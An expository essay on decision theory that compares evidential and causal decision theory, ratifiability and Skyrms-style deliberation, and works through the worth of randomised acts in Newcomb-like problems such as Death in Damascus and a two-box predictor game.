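# Randomised acts in decision theory and the probabilities of their outcomes

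## Decisions that undermine themselves

Decision theory studies how a person should choose when she is unsure what her choices will lead to. It ranks the acts open to her based on what she believes and wants. In a small and much-discussed class of problems, the ranking keeps changing as she thinks, because whichever act she leans towards, her leaning is evidence that another would turn out better. A common remedy is to randomise: she chooses odds over the available acts and lets a coin, or some other chance process, settle which one she does. Whether this helps depends on the probabilities she should attach to the outcomes of the randomised act, which are easy to get wrong.

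### Expected utility, evidential and causal

The basic quantity is expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing. A credence is her degree of belief that something is true, measured as a probability. To find an act's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if she does the act, then adds the results. In an easy case from Plommer's *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015), one box holds $10, and another holds $21 if a fair coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. Counting each dollar as one unit of utility, as Plommer does throughout, the first box has an expected utility of 10 and the second 10.5, so she should take the second.

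The probabilities used to calculate an act's expected utility have to vary with the act. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that whether she is going to pass or fail, studying would only make her miss some fun, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat the chance of passing as the same whatever she does. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. With those figures, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6. Decision theorists disagree about the sense in which the probabilities should vary with the act, and so about how to interpret "its probability if she does the act".

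Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by the outcomes a person should expect on learning that she does it. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by the outcomes it would bring about, holding fixed whatever it cannot influence. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, sets the two side by side in a common framework. With slightly simpler symbols, the formulas are:

EDT: V(A) = Σ Cr(K | A) × u(A, K)

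CDT: U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × u(A, K)

Here K ranges over the possible states of the world, specified in every respect that matters to the outcome and that the act cannot influence; u(A, K) is the utility of doing A when K holds; and Cr(K | A) is the credence in K on the supposition that she does A. The two theories differ only in that evidential decision theory lets the act count as evidence about K and causal decision theory does not. Causal decision theorists also write their formula in other ways. Plommer, for example, weights each outcome by the credence that it would follow if the person did the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the versions make equivalent recommendations in any case that meets their background assumptions.

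The two theories agree about the student, because studying is evidence of passing and also helps cause it. They disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not help cause. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone, or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast your choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that you would take that box alone. If you are 95% confident in the forecast, then on EDT taking one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so you should take one. On CDT, if q is your credence that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both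 is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so you should take both.

Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years and still disagree. One-boxers point out that people who leave the $1,000 nearly always get a million. Two-boxers answer that those people were lucky to have a full box in front of them, and that a friend who had looked inside the opaque box would advise taking both whatever she saw. More important for what follows, q changes as you make up your mind. If you become sure that you will take both boxes, you should also become sure that the opaque box is empty. That is bad news, but it gives a causal decision theorist no reason to change course, because in the causal calculation taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more at every value of q.

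### The two-box game

A small change to the set-up removes that stability. Plommer describes a game show with two opaque boxes, A and B, one of which holds $100. You may open one box and keep its contents, and opening A pays an extra $10 whatever it contains. A predictor whom you trust completely has tried to frustrate you by putting the $100 in the box it predicted you would not open.

| | $100 is in A | $100 is in B |
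|---|---|---|
| Take A | $110 | $10 |
| Take B | $0 | $100 |

Let p be your credence that the $100 is in A. On CDT, taking A is worth 110p + 10(1 − p) = 100p + 10, and taking B is worth 100(1 − p). A is at least as good as B when 100p + 10 ≥ 100 − 100p, that is, when p ≥ 9/20. Without the extra $10, the threshold would be 1/2.

So a causal decision theorist can advise you only relative to a value of p, and p will not hold still. Suppose you have watched the show many times and the money was in A half the time, so that you start with p = 1/2. Then A is worth 60 and B is worth 50, and you lean towards A. But you know that you are leaning, and you trust the predictor to have seen it coming. Your credence that the $100 is in A has to match your credence that you will take B, since the money is always in the box you leave alone. The more confident you are of taking A, the worse A looks:

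| Credence that you will take A | p | Worth of A | Worth of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 110 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 85 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 35 | 75 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

If you settle on A, you end up in the bottom row, where B is better by $90. If you then switch and settle on B, you end up in the top row, where A is better by $110. Plommer separates two worries here. One is about what you ought to do: if the advice flips whenever you accept it, which piece of advice was right? The other is about how deliberation could ever finish, since a person who keeps following the advice may swing between the boxes for good. (Somewhere between the rows for 0.5 and 0.75 there is a credence at which the boxes look equally good and the pull in either direction stops.)

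An evidential decision theorist avoids this loop. Supposing that you take A, the money is in B and you get $10; supposing that you take B, you get nothing. A is therefore better by $10, whatever you learn about your own inclination. But EDT can also give uncomfortable verdicts, as Schwarz shows in *Back to ratificationism?* with a more lopsided game. If the predictor expected you to open the black box, it holds $2 and the white box holds a million. If the predictor expected you to open the white box, it holds $1 and the black box holds $1,000. A follower of EDT opens the black box, because $2 is more than $1. She does so almost certain that the other box holds a million dollars and that nothing she does now can change that. Schwarz finds this just as irrational as taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He grants that the example won't persuade anyone who is happy to take one box there, which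 seems right, because it restates the old disagreement with more money forgone. Still, it explains why people who have sided with CDT are reluctant to escape the loop by switching to EDT.

This kind of loop can arise without a predictor. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) examines a case from the philosopher Andy Egan in which Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Shooting and hitting is worth 10 to her, shooting and missing −10, and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot, but she knows that a certain brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, and that most people who shoot have it. As long as she thinks she is unlikely to shoot, she also thinks she probably lacks the lesion and would hit, so shooting looks better. Once she intends to shoot, she thinks she probably has the lesion and would miss, so not shooting looks better.

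Egan took this as a counterexample to CDT because CDT endorses shooting, which he considered plainly irrational. Armendt replies that the endorsement was correct only for Mary's initial credences. Once she takes her own inclination to shoot into account and recalculates, CDT favours refraining, so Egan has applied an earlier verdict at a later time. This seems a good answer to the charge that a causal decision theorist must tell Mary to fire a shot she expects to miss. But it does not by itself break the loop, because if Mary becomes sure that she won't shoot, she again has reason to think her aim is good, which favours shooting. Armendt tries to end the process by having Mary adjust her credences gradually.

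### Ratifiability

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey supplied a name for what goes wrong. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) he proposed that people should make ratifiable decisions. An act is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as every alternative once you are sure that you will do it. Skyrms makes this exact. Write U(B | A) for the causal expected utility of B, calculated with the credences you would have if you were certain of doing A. Then A is ratifiable when

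U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B.

Both sides of the comparison use the credences a person would have after deciding on A. The test is whether someone who has decided on A, and has drawn the obvious conclusions from that decision, would want to switch to another option.

In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor you trust completely, taking both boxes passes the test. If you are sure you will take both, the opaque box is empty, so taking both gives you $1,000 rather than nothing. Taking one box fails, because if you are sure you will take only one, the opaque box contains $1,000,000 and taking both would give you $1,001,000. Jeffrey, who worked within EDT, intended the test to reach the causal verdict in such cases without adding causal notions to the formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later conceded that it does not make the two theories agree in every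 case.

In the two-box game neither pure act passes. (A pure act is one of the basic options, done without randomising.) The relevant figures are the top and bottom rows of the table above:

U(A | A) = 10, but U(B | A) = 100.

U(B | B) = 0, but U(A | B) = 110.

Whichever box you decide to take, you can foresee wishing you had decided on the other. You therefore cannot follow the instruction "Choose a ratifiable act", at least when the two boxes are your only options.

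The instruction has a worse problem, which Schwarz credits to earlier work by Skyrms. It arises when the example of the black and white boxes includes a third option, opening neither, which pays one cent. If the predictor expected you to open neither, both boxes are empty. Opening neither is ratifiable, because a person who is sure of doing so expects to find nothing in the boxes and prefers the cent. It is also the only ratifiable option. Yet opening either box guarantees at least a dollar, so it would be absurd to insist on the cent. Being ratifiable is therefore not enough to make an act reasonable. Philosophers who write about unstable decisions disagree about whether failing to be ratifiable is enough to make an act unreasonable.

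### Death in Damascus

The classic case is older than the two-box game and has the same structure. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, one of the founding papers of CDT, Gibbard and Harper (1978) retell the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death knocks at his door the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Armendt notes that W. Somerset Maugham told a version in his 1933 play *Sheppey*, and that other versions, set in different cities, go back to the ninth century or earlier.

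Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by letting the man know how Death works. Death fills in his appointment book weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book lists the city where he will be. If the man thinks the book probably lists Damascus, Aleppo is the better place to be. But when he notices that he is about to leave for Aleppo, he should think that the book probably lists Aleppo, and Damascus becomes the better place, so neither choice is ratifiable. The original problem is symmetrical because the cities differ only in whether Death will be there. Armendt points out that a small incentive against travel makes it asymmetrical, and the extra $10 for box A has the same effect in Plommer's game.

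Plommer reports that Gibbard and Harper considered the instability an oddity of these cases, not a defect in CDT. Plommer remarks that this is little help to anyone deciding what to do in such a case.

### Predictors that foresee the act and predictors that foresee the odds

A natural option for the man is to toss a coin and go to Aleppo if it lands heads or stay if it lands tails. This is a randomised act, in which he chooses odds over the pure acts and a chance process settles which of them he does. Philosophers also call it a mixed act or mixed decision, and game theorists call it a mixed strategy. The odds need not be even. In the two-box game, you might commit to opening A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, using a die, a random-number table or some process in your own head. Right after you commit, and before the draw, you should have credence 0.7 that you will open A.

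According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the coin gives the man in Damascus a ratifiable option, assuming Death cannot predict how it lands. Armendt also thinks the coin is a plausible answer, but cautions that it adds an option to the problem, and that solving the enlarged problem is not the same as solving the original one. In a 1985 version by the philosopher Paul Weirich, the coin does not help, because Death would know if the man randomised and would find him wherever he was.

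Skyrms discusses the assumption about the coin in a note to his Mean Demon story, a relative of the Damascus story in which a demon predicts your choice and arranges matters to hurt you. If you could randomise without penalty, and the demon's arrangements were uncorrelated with what you chose, there would be a ratifiable act. But Skyrms writes that randomising may carry a penalty, or that the demon may be able to predict that you will randomise, or even predict the outcome. He concludes that we can't assume there is a ratifiable act.

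Plommer develops the last of these possibilities by distinguishing two kinds of predictor. An act predictor (Plommer's type 1) foresees which pure act you finally do, even if you got there by tossing a coin. An odds predictor (Plommer's type 2) foresees only the odds you chose, not the result of the draw. When people decide outright, the two are indistinguishable, because someone who simply takes box A has chosen it with probability 1. But suppose you let a fair coin choose your box. An odds predictor knows that you will toss the coin but not which box you will open, so the description of the game needs a further rule for where the $100 goes when the forecast is "even odds". With an act predictor, the original description is already complete, because the $100 is in the box you will not open, even if the coin decides which one that is.

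Plommer argues that Death must be an act predictor, because the point of the story is that nobody cheats Death, and a man with a coin would get away half the time if Death could foresee only the odds. The philosopher David Wallace, whom Plommer quotes, is more cautious. He recommends choosing at random if Death is a very good predictor, but is less sure that his analysis applies if Death's powers amount to prophecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia's verdict depends on the other reading, in which Death cannot foresee how the coin will land. Gibbard and Harper's version of the story does not settle which reading is right, because the man in it never considers a coin. An act predictor need not be supernatural. If the "coin" is some process in a person's own brain, a sufficiently detailed scan might reveal its outcome along with everything else about her.

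A person who has decided to randomise knows her odds of opening each box and has some credence about where the $100 lies. Can she work out the value of her randomised act from these alone, or does she also need to know what kind of predictor filled the boxes?

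## Deliberating to a point of balance and randomising there

The philosophers who first recommended randomising in such cases assumed that the odds and the credence were enough. Their proposals rest on a theory of deliberation that Skyrms developed in the 1980s and set out most fully in a 1990 book. In this theory, a person deliberates in small steps, rather than working out which act is best and then doing it, as on the usual picture. When she finds that box A looks better, she becomes a little more confident that she will take it, considers what this implies about where the money is, and calculates again.

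### Skyrms's rounds of deliberation

A person who has not made up her mind still has credences about what she will do. Skyrms calls these her state of indecision. Each round of deliberation has four steps:

1. She calculates the causal expected utility of each pure act from her present credences about the world.
2. She averages these figures, weighting each by her credence that she will do that act. The average is the worth of the status quo.
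3. She becomes more confident that she will do one of the acts that beat the average, and raises her credence in no other act.
4. She adjusts her beliefs about the world to fit, and starts again.

Many rules meet the description in the third step. They all come to rest in the same places, as Pacuit notes in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, a set of lecture slides on Skyrms's work, namely wherever no act beats the average. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, quotes a rule that Skyrms suggested in 1984. In slightly simpler symbols:

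new Cr(A) = (k × Cr(A) + gain(A)) ÷ (k + the sum of all the gains)

Here gain(A) is the amount by which A's expected utility exceeds the average, or zero if it does not. The number k measures her caution, and a larger k means she takes smaller steps.

The usual method for the fourth step is to hold fixed the agent's credences about the world conditional on each act. This is easy in the two-box game, because her credence that the money is in A always equals her credence that she will take B.

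Start from even credences, with k = 100. A is worth 60, B is worth 50 and the average is 55, so A has a gain of 5 and B has none. Your new credence that you will take A is (50 + 5) ÷ (100 + 5), or about 0.524. You should now think it slightly less likely that the money is in A, so A is worth a little less than before and B a little more. The next rounds go like this:

| Round | Credence that you will take A | Worth of A | Worth of B | Average |
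|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| 1 | 0.524 | 57.6 | 52.4 | 55.1 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 56.5 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| 3 | 0.542 | 55.8 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| 4 | 0.545 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| 5 | 0.547 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 55.0 |
| Limit | 0.550 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

The credence gradually rises towards 0.55, or 11/20. At that point your credence that the money is in A is 9/20, both boxes have an expected value of $55, and the rule leaves your credences unchanged. If you had started at 0.9, you would have come down to the same point. A balance point is a set of credences that deliberation gives you no reason to change.

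If the steps are too large, the process may never settle. With k = 1, the same rule takes you from 0.5 to 0.92, then to 0.01, then to 0.99, and you keep swinging between the boxes forever. Schwarz says the process always reaches a balance point if you model it as continuous, which amounts to making the steps as small as you like.

At the start, A is worth 60 and B only 50. On Skyrms's account, as Pacuit presents it, you would still be incoherent to stop there and open A if you thought there was any chance that further thought would change your decision, assuming you lose nothing by thinking longer. Schwarz likes the general picture but has doubts about the third step, because it is not obvious why discovering that A is better should make you very slightly more confident that you will take it, or how much more confident. Joyce's answer, roughly, is that you should expect yourself to do what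 you judge best. This explains why your confidence that you will take A should rise, but not by how much.

### Why a balance point always exists

The two-box game has a balance point. Let x be your credence that you will take A. The advantage of A over B is then 110 − 200x, which falls continuously from 110 when x is 0 to −90 when x is 1, so it must be zero somewhere in between.

With more than two acts, this simple argument is not enough. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, appeals instead to a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer. We can treat a round of deliberation as a function that takes one set of credences and returns another. If there are finitely many acts and states of the world, the possible sets of credences form a closed and bounded space that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Brouwer proved that any continuous function from such a space to itself maps at least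 one point to itself. A balance point is a set of credences that the round leaves unchanged, so at least one exists if the function is continuous. The same kind of argument shows that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, randomised if need be, such that no player would gain by changing only her own.

The theorem requires continuity, which means that a tiny change in the credences that go into a round must never make the result jump. Arntzenius admits that some conceivable predictors break this condition, such as one that pays you a large sum if you end up with some credence in more than one act and nothing if you end up certain. He doubts that any physical system could behave like this, since the laws of nature are plausibly continuous.

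A problem can also have several balance points, and some may be bad. In Schwarz's game with the black and white boxes and the third option of opening neither for a cent, someone who begins almost certain that she will open neither ends up completely certain of it. There is a much better balance point, where she is undecided between the boxes but leans heavily towards the white one. Arntzenius adds a requirement that an ideally rational person be at a balance point that no other beats. In his final version, she does not go through the rounds of deliberation at all, because she would never have had the wrong credences to begin with.

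### Credences about one's own acts

The procedure assumes that a person can have credences about what she is about to do. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn denied that she can, at least while she is still deciding. One argument for their view starts from a common account of credence, on which a person's degree of belief shows in the odds at which she would bet. If she accepts a bet that she will take box A, she has a new reason to take box A. The odds she is willing to accept then depend on what she would do with the bet in hand, and they no longer measure how likely she thought the act was.

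In another argument, Levi supposes that you are certain you will choose rationally. Once you judge an act to be second best, you must then be certain that you won't do it. But on Levi's view, an act you are certain you won't do is not an option for you, so you could never have compared it with the others.

Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have disputed the argument from bets. The natural reply is that it shows, at most, that bets are a poor way to measure these credences, just as a thermometer that warms the water is a poor way to measure a temperature the water still has. Alan Hájek has rejected the thesis itself, arguing that a person can rationally predict her choice while she deliberates about it. Everyday cases seem to support him. Someone who has ordered coffee every morning for ten years is surely confident, while she looks at the menu, that she will order it again.

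Levi's other argument does point to a real difficulty, which Skyrms discusses under the heading of self-knowledge. He considers a person who knows that she will maximise expected utility after receiving some further information, and who knows which act she would choose on each thing she might learn. He proves that she must already be certain of choosing a ratifiable act. So in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, she gives no credence to taking one box even before she starts to deliberate. If she faces the Mean Demon and cannot randomise, no act is ratifiable, so she cannot have this much self-knowledge without contradiction. Skyrms comments that self-knowledge of this kind "flirts with paradox". But the difficulty comes from how much she knows about her eventual choice. Nothing in the proof counts against a person having credences about her acts in the middle of Skyrms's rounds, when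 she does not know where her deliberation will end.

If Levi and Spohn were right, the rounds of deliberation could never begin, but a person could still toss a coin. Once she has left the choice to the coin, opening box A is a possible outcome of the toss, and Levi and Spohn would have no reason to object to her giving it a credence of 1/2.

### Harper, Arntzenius and Wallace on what to do at the balance point

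Harper proposes that you choose only among ratifiable acts, including randomised ones. If several are ratifiable, you take the one with the highest expected utility. He recasts Death in Damascus as a game in which meeting Death is worth −100 to the man and escaping is worth 0. Skyrms's rounds of deliberation leave the man with credence 1/2 that he will stay. Harper thinks the man has by then turned himself into a chance device, so that if someone forced him to choose, he would have an even chance of going either way without needing a coin. Even odds are worth −50 to him whichever city Death visits. With any other odds, he should expect to find Death in whichever city he is more likely to choose.

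Harper also considers a version in which staying is worth an extra 5, because the man could visit his mother, and says that deliberation still stops at 1/2. This looks like a slip. If the man's credence that Death is in Damascus matches his credence that he will stay there, the two cities are equally good when both credences are 0.525. Even odds instead guarantee him an expected value of −47.5 wherever Death goes. The two points also differ in the two-box game, where a fair coin gets you $55 on average whichever box holds the money, provided the coin is independent of the money's location, while deliberation settles at 11/20.

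A better advertisement for the proposal is a game that Harper borrows from Skyrms. You may pick one of three shells, and a very good predictor has arranged the money as follows:

| Forecast | Under shell 1 | Under shell 2 | Under shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You pick shell 1 | 10 cents | nothing | nothing |
| You pick shell 2 | nothing | $10 | $100 |
| You pick shell 3 | nothing | $200 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure act, so a rule that allows only ratifiable pure acts requires you to take the 10 cents. This is absurd in the same way as insisting on the cent in Schwarz's game. If randomised acts are allowed, picking shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable. By Harper's method this act is worth about $73. Skyrms's rounds of deliberation also lead to it, unless you begin with a credence above 0.9986 that the predictor foresaw shell 1.

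Arntzenius arrives at the balance point by thinking about regret. His maxim, which he takes from Edith Piaf's song, is that people who decide rationally should never see their own regret coming. In his example, adapted from Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to Johnny if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, since he would die too. Not pressing is worth 0. He is 90% confident that he is a psychopath if he presses, and certain that he is not if he doesn't. At first his credence that he is a psychopath is only 1%, so pressing has an expected value of 8.9. Once he has decided to press, its expected value is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89.

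The two acts are equally good when Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, which requires a credence of 10/99, or about 0.1, that he will press. (Arntzenius prints 9/110 and 10/110, but at those figures pressing is still worth 1.) Arntzenius claims that a rational Johnny would finish deliberating with the credences that make the two acts equally good.

Arntzenius is tentatively inclined to say that making a "mixed decision" is just having those credences at the end of a rational deliberation. He argues that people hardly ever have a chance device to which they can delegate a choice, and that someone who had one would face a different problem, with infinitely many options, one for each setting of the device. On this reading, Johnny makes no random draw. Decision theory becomes a theory of which credences about one's acts are rational, and it gives no grounds for criticising Johnny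 whether he presses or holds back. Arntzenius calls this odd, "to say the least". It also makes his proposal the most vulnerable of the three to Levi's and Spohn's objections, because the proposal is entirely about credences in one's own acts.

In a talk on the probabilities of acts, Joyce separates two versions of the maxim. On the strong version, you cannot rationally choose an act if you know that you will regret choosing it. On the weak version, this holds only if you have an alternative that you would not regret. When you can choose only between boxes A and B, every option violates the strong version and the weak version does not apply. If you can also choose a randomised act that you would not regret, the weak version rules out both pure acts. Whether the weak version rules them out therefore depends on whether such a randomised act really exists.

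In *Diachronic Rationality and Prediction-Based Games*, Wallace (2010) mainly studies the requirement that a rational person act consistently over time, using simple games in which people predict one another's acts. According to Plommer, Wallace means randomising in the ordinary sense, in which a person chooses odds. Wallace discusses in detail predictors that foresee those odds, and both he and Arntzenius prove that a ratifiable randomised act always exists in such cases.

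All three proposals face a puzzle from game theory. At a balance point the pure acts are equally good, so if the worth of a lottery over them is the average of their worths, every such lottery is equally good too. Gibbard, in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, finds it strange that game theorists recommend one set of odds when, by their own reasoning about expected utility, any of the moves in the lottery, and any other lottery over those moves, would be just as rational. In the two-box game, at the balance point, you have no positive reason to prefer odds of 11/20 to opening A outright. Those odds are distinctive because after adopting them you still find them as good as anything else.

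### Independent draws and the odds predictor

Everything so far relies on the second step of the rounds, where the worth of a state of indecision is the average of the worths of the pure acts. Skyrms's book, as Plommer points out, asserts this without argument. Harper takes the justification from game theory. When two players roll dice in separate rooms, the result of one roll is no evidence about the result of the other. Suppose the other player has adopted odds that give her move B a chance of y. Harper's condition is that

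Ch(B | S) = y

for every strategy S, pure or randomised, that you might adopt. Learning what you have chosen may change your opinion about which odds she is using. It does not change the chance of B under any given odds. If your own draw is also independent of her move, each of your pure acts meets the same spread of moves whether you do it outright or because a die told you to. In the two-box game this gives

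U(open A with probability q) = q × U(A) + (1 − q) × U(B).

This is hardly controversial in a game between people with dice. To apply it to Death, Harper has to add the explicit assumption that Death is an odds predictor.

Plommer accepts that the remedy works against such a predictor, and shows this with a version of the two-box game in which the host foresees the probability q with which you will open A. If q is above 11/20, the host puts the $100 in B. If q is below 11/20, he puts it in A. If q is exactly 11/20, he makes his own random draw, putting it in A with probability 9/20 and in B with probability 11/20.

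Suppose you settle on q = 0.7. You can be sure that the money is in B, so your plan is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37, while opening B outright is worth 100. With q = 0.4 you can be sure that the money is in A, so your plan is worth 0.4 × 110 = 44, while opening A outright is worth 110. Any odds other than 11/20 fail in one of these ways. At 11/20, A is worth 9/20 × 110 + 11/20 × 10 = 55, and B is worth 11/20 × 100 = 55. Since your draw and the host's are independent, you can multiply their probabilities to find how often each outcome occurs:

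| You open | The $100 is in | Probability | You get | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 11/20 × 9/20 = 0.2475 | $110 | 27.225 |
| A | B | 11/20 × 11/20 = 0.3025 | $10 | 3.025 |
| B | A | 9/20 × 9/20 = 0.2025 | $0 | 0 |
| B | B | 9/20 × 11/20 = 0.2475 | $100 | 24.750 |

The contributions add up to $55. Opening either box outright would also be worth $55, so you have no reason to revise the plan. You find the $100 almost half the time, even though the host foresaw your odds perfectly. You would get $10 if he foresaw that you were certain to open A, and nothing if he foresaw that you were certain to open B.

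There is a balance point here only because of the host's draw at exactly 11/20. His behaviour jumps at 11/20, so Brouwer's theorem does not guarantee a balance point, and if he always put the money in B when he foresaw 11/20, no odds would be ratifiable. If instead the chance of the money being in A fell continuously from 1 to 0 as q rose, it would equal 9/20 at some value of q, and you could settle at that value.

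The ratifiable odds are also not the most profitable. If you open A with probability 0.54, the host puts the money in A every time, and you average 0.54 × 110 = $59.40. A follower of EDT would prefer this to $55. A causal decision theorist cannot settle on these odds, because once she has chosen them, she is sure that the money is in A and would rather open A with certainty.

If an act predictor replaces the host and the odds stay at 11/20, your credence that the money is in A is still 9/20, but the two rows of the table in which you find the $100 can no longer occur.

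## Calculating what a randomised act is worth

### The pet bet

Plommer uses a bet about pets to explain the problem. You have agreed to adopt two brothers, Tom and Tim, from an animal shelter without knowing their species. The staff will toss a fair coin and send cats if it lands heads and dogs if it lands tails. You and a friend decide to bet $100 on Tim's species. Betting on either species is fair, because you are as likely to win $100 as to lose it. Your friend then suggests a way to settle who takes which side. You must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom turns out to be a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom turns out to be a dog.

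You are certain to lose, because the brothers belong to the same species. Your friend could plausibly argue that the arrangement is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0, because each side of the bet has an expected value of zero and you have an even chance of ending up on either side. But those zeros are wrong here, because a bet that Tim is a dog has an expected value of zero only when you know nothing about Tom. Under your friend's rule, you make that bet only when Tom is a cat, and then it is worth −$100.

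Averaging sometimes gives the right answer. In a companion example, you can bet $10 on a boxing match. Bill, the champion, has a 0.7 chance of winning, and a successful bet on him earns you $2. Ted, the underdog, has a 0.3 chance, and a successful bet on him earns you $30. A bet on Bill is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6, and a bet on Ted is worth 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 10 = 2. If you toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, the average is 0.2. Weighting each payoff by its overall probability gives the same answer: 0.35 × 2 + 0.15 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.2. The two methods agree because the result of the toss is no evidence about who will win the fight.

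A randomised act has the same structure. Each pure act is a bet on the state of the world, and the draw selects which bet you make. Call the randomised act M. Once you have settled on it, its worth is

U(M | M) = Σ Cr(A | M) × Cr(K | A, M) × u(A, K)

where the sum runs over every pure act A and every state K. The middle term is your credence in K on the supposition that you chose M and the draw selected A. If the draw is independent of the state, its result would not change your credence in K, so you can replace this term with Cr(K | M). The sum then becomes the plain average of the pure acts' worths, weighted by the odds.

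Before averaging, you should check whether learning the result of the draw would change your opinion about the state of the world. If it would not, the plain average is correct. Otherwise, it is correct only when the payoffs happen to cancel the error.

### The two-box game with an act predictor

Suppose that an act predictor has filled the boxes and you have settled on opening A with probability 11/20. Only two combinations are then possible:

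| The draw selects | The $100 is in | Probability | You follow the draw | You open A regardless | You open B regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 11/20 | $10 | $10 | $100 |
| B | A | 9/20 | $0 | $110 | $0 |
| Expected value | | | $5.50 | $55 | $55 |

Each pure act is worth 55, as it was with the odds predictor. The randomised act is worth only 5.5, because the most you can get from it is the extra $10 for opening A. Once you have settled on these odds, you would rather open either box outright, by a margin of 49.5. Your odds and your credence about the boxes are the same with both predictors, so to work out what the randomised act is worth, you also need to know whether the predictor foresaw the draw.

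Plommer makes the same point by contradiction. Suppose the draw were independent of the money's location. You would then have a 9/20 × 11/20 = 99/400 chance of opening B and finding the $100 there. (The preprint of his paper mistakenly has 101/400.) You would have the same chance of finding it in A, for a total of 49.5%. But you are certain that the predictor put the money in the box you don't open, so your credence that you will find it must be zero. A 49.5% chance of $100 is worth $49.50, which is the whole difference between the two answers.

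Other odds do no better. If you open A with probability q, then following the draw is worth 10q, opening A outright is worth 110 − 100q, and opening B outright is worth 100q:

| Probability of opening A | Opening A outright | Opening B outright | Plain average | True worth of the randomised act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 85 | 25 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 50 | 55 | 5 |
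| 0.55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 35 | 75 | 45 | 7.5 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 90 | 27 | 9 |

In every row, the randomised act is worth less than either pure act. The error matters more for Arntzenius than for Wallace, since Arntzenius's examples are mainly of this kind.

### Why the randomised act always loses when there are two acts

Plommer generalises the result to any problem with two acts and two states in which neither pure act is ratifiable. He has to assume that once you know which pure act you do, learning the odds that led to it doesn't change your credence in either state, so Cr(K | A, M) = Cr(K | A) for every M. The assumption holds for an act predictor, which responds only to the final act.

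Let q again be the probability of A. With this assumption, the formula for the randomised act becomes

U(M | M) = q × U(A | A) + (1 − q) × U(B | B).

This is also a weighted average, but it uses the value each pure act has for someone who is sure she will do it. The plain average uses U(A | M) and U(B | M), the values the pure acts have for someone who knows only her odds. In the two-box game, U(A | A) is 10 and U(B | B) is 0, so this average is 10q.

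Now suppose you have settled on M and consider doing A outright. Your credences about the state are a blend of those you would have if you were sure of A and those you would have if you were sure of B, so

U(A | M) = q × U(A | A) + (1 − q) × U(A | B).

Subtracting the first formula from the second, and then doing the same for B, gives

U(A | M) − U(M | M) = (1 − q) × [U(A | B) − U(B | B)]

U(B | M) − U(M | M) = q × [U(B | A) − U(A | A)].

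Both brackets are positive, which is what it means for neither pure act to be ratifiable. (The preprint has one of these inequalities the wrong way round, but its conclusion is right.) So as long as q is strictly between 0 and 1, you would rather do either pure act than go ahead with the randomised one. In the two-box game, A is better by 110(1 − q) and B by 90q, and both margins are 49.5 when q = 11/20. The randomised act loses because each pure act gives you a reason to switch, which is also what made randomising look attractive.

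The proof also works with a fallible predictor. Suppose the act predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever box you open. Then U(A | A) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 110 = 20 and U(B | B) = 0.1 × 100 = 10. The boxes look equally good when you open A with probability 9/16, and each is then worth 55. But the randomised act is worth 9/16 × 20 + 7/16 × 10, or about 15.6. If the predictor is right 55% of the time or less, opening A outright is ratifiable, so the problem disappears.

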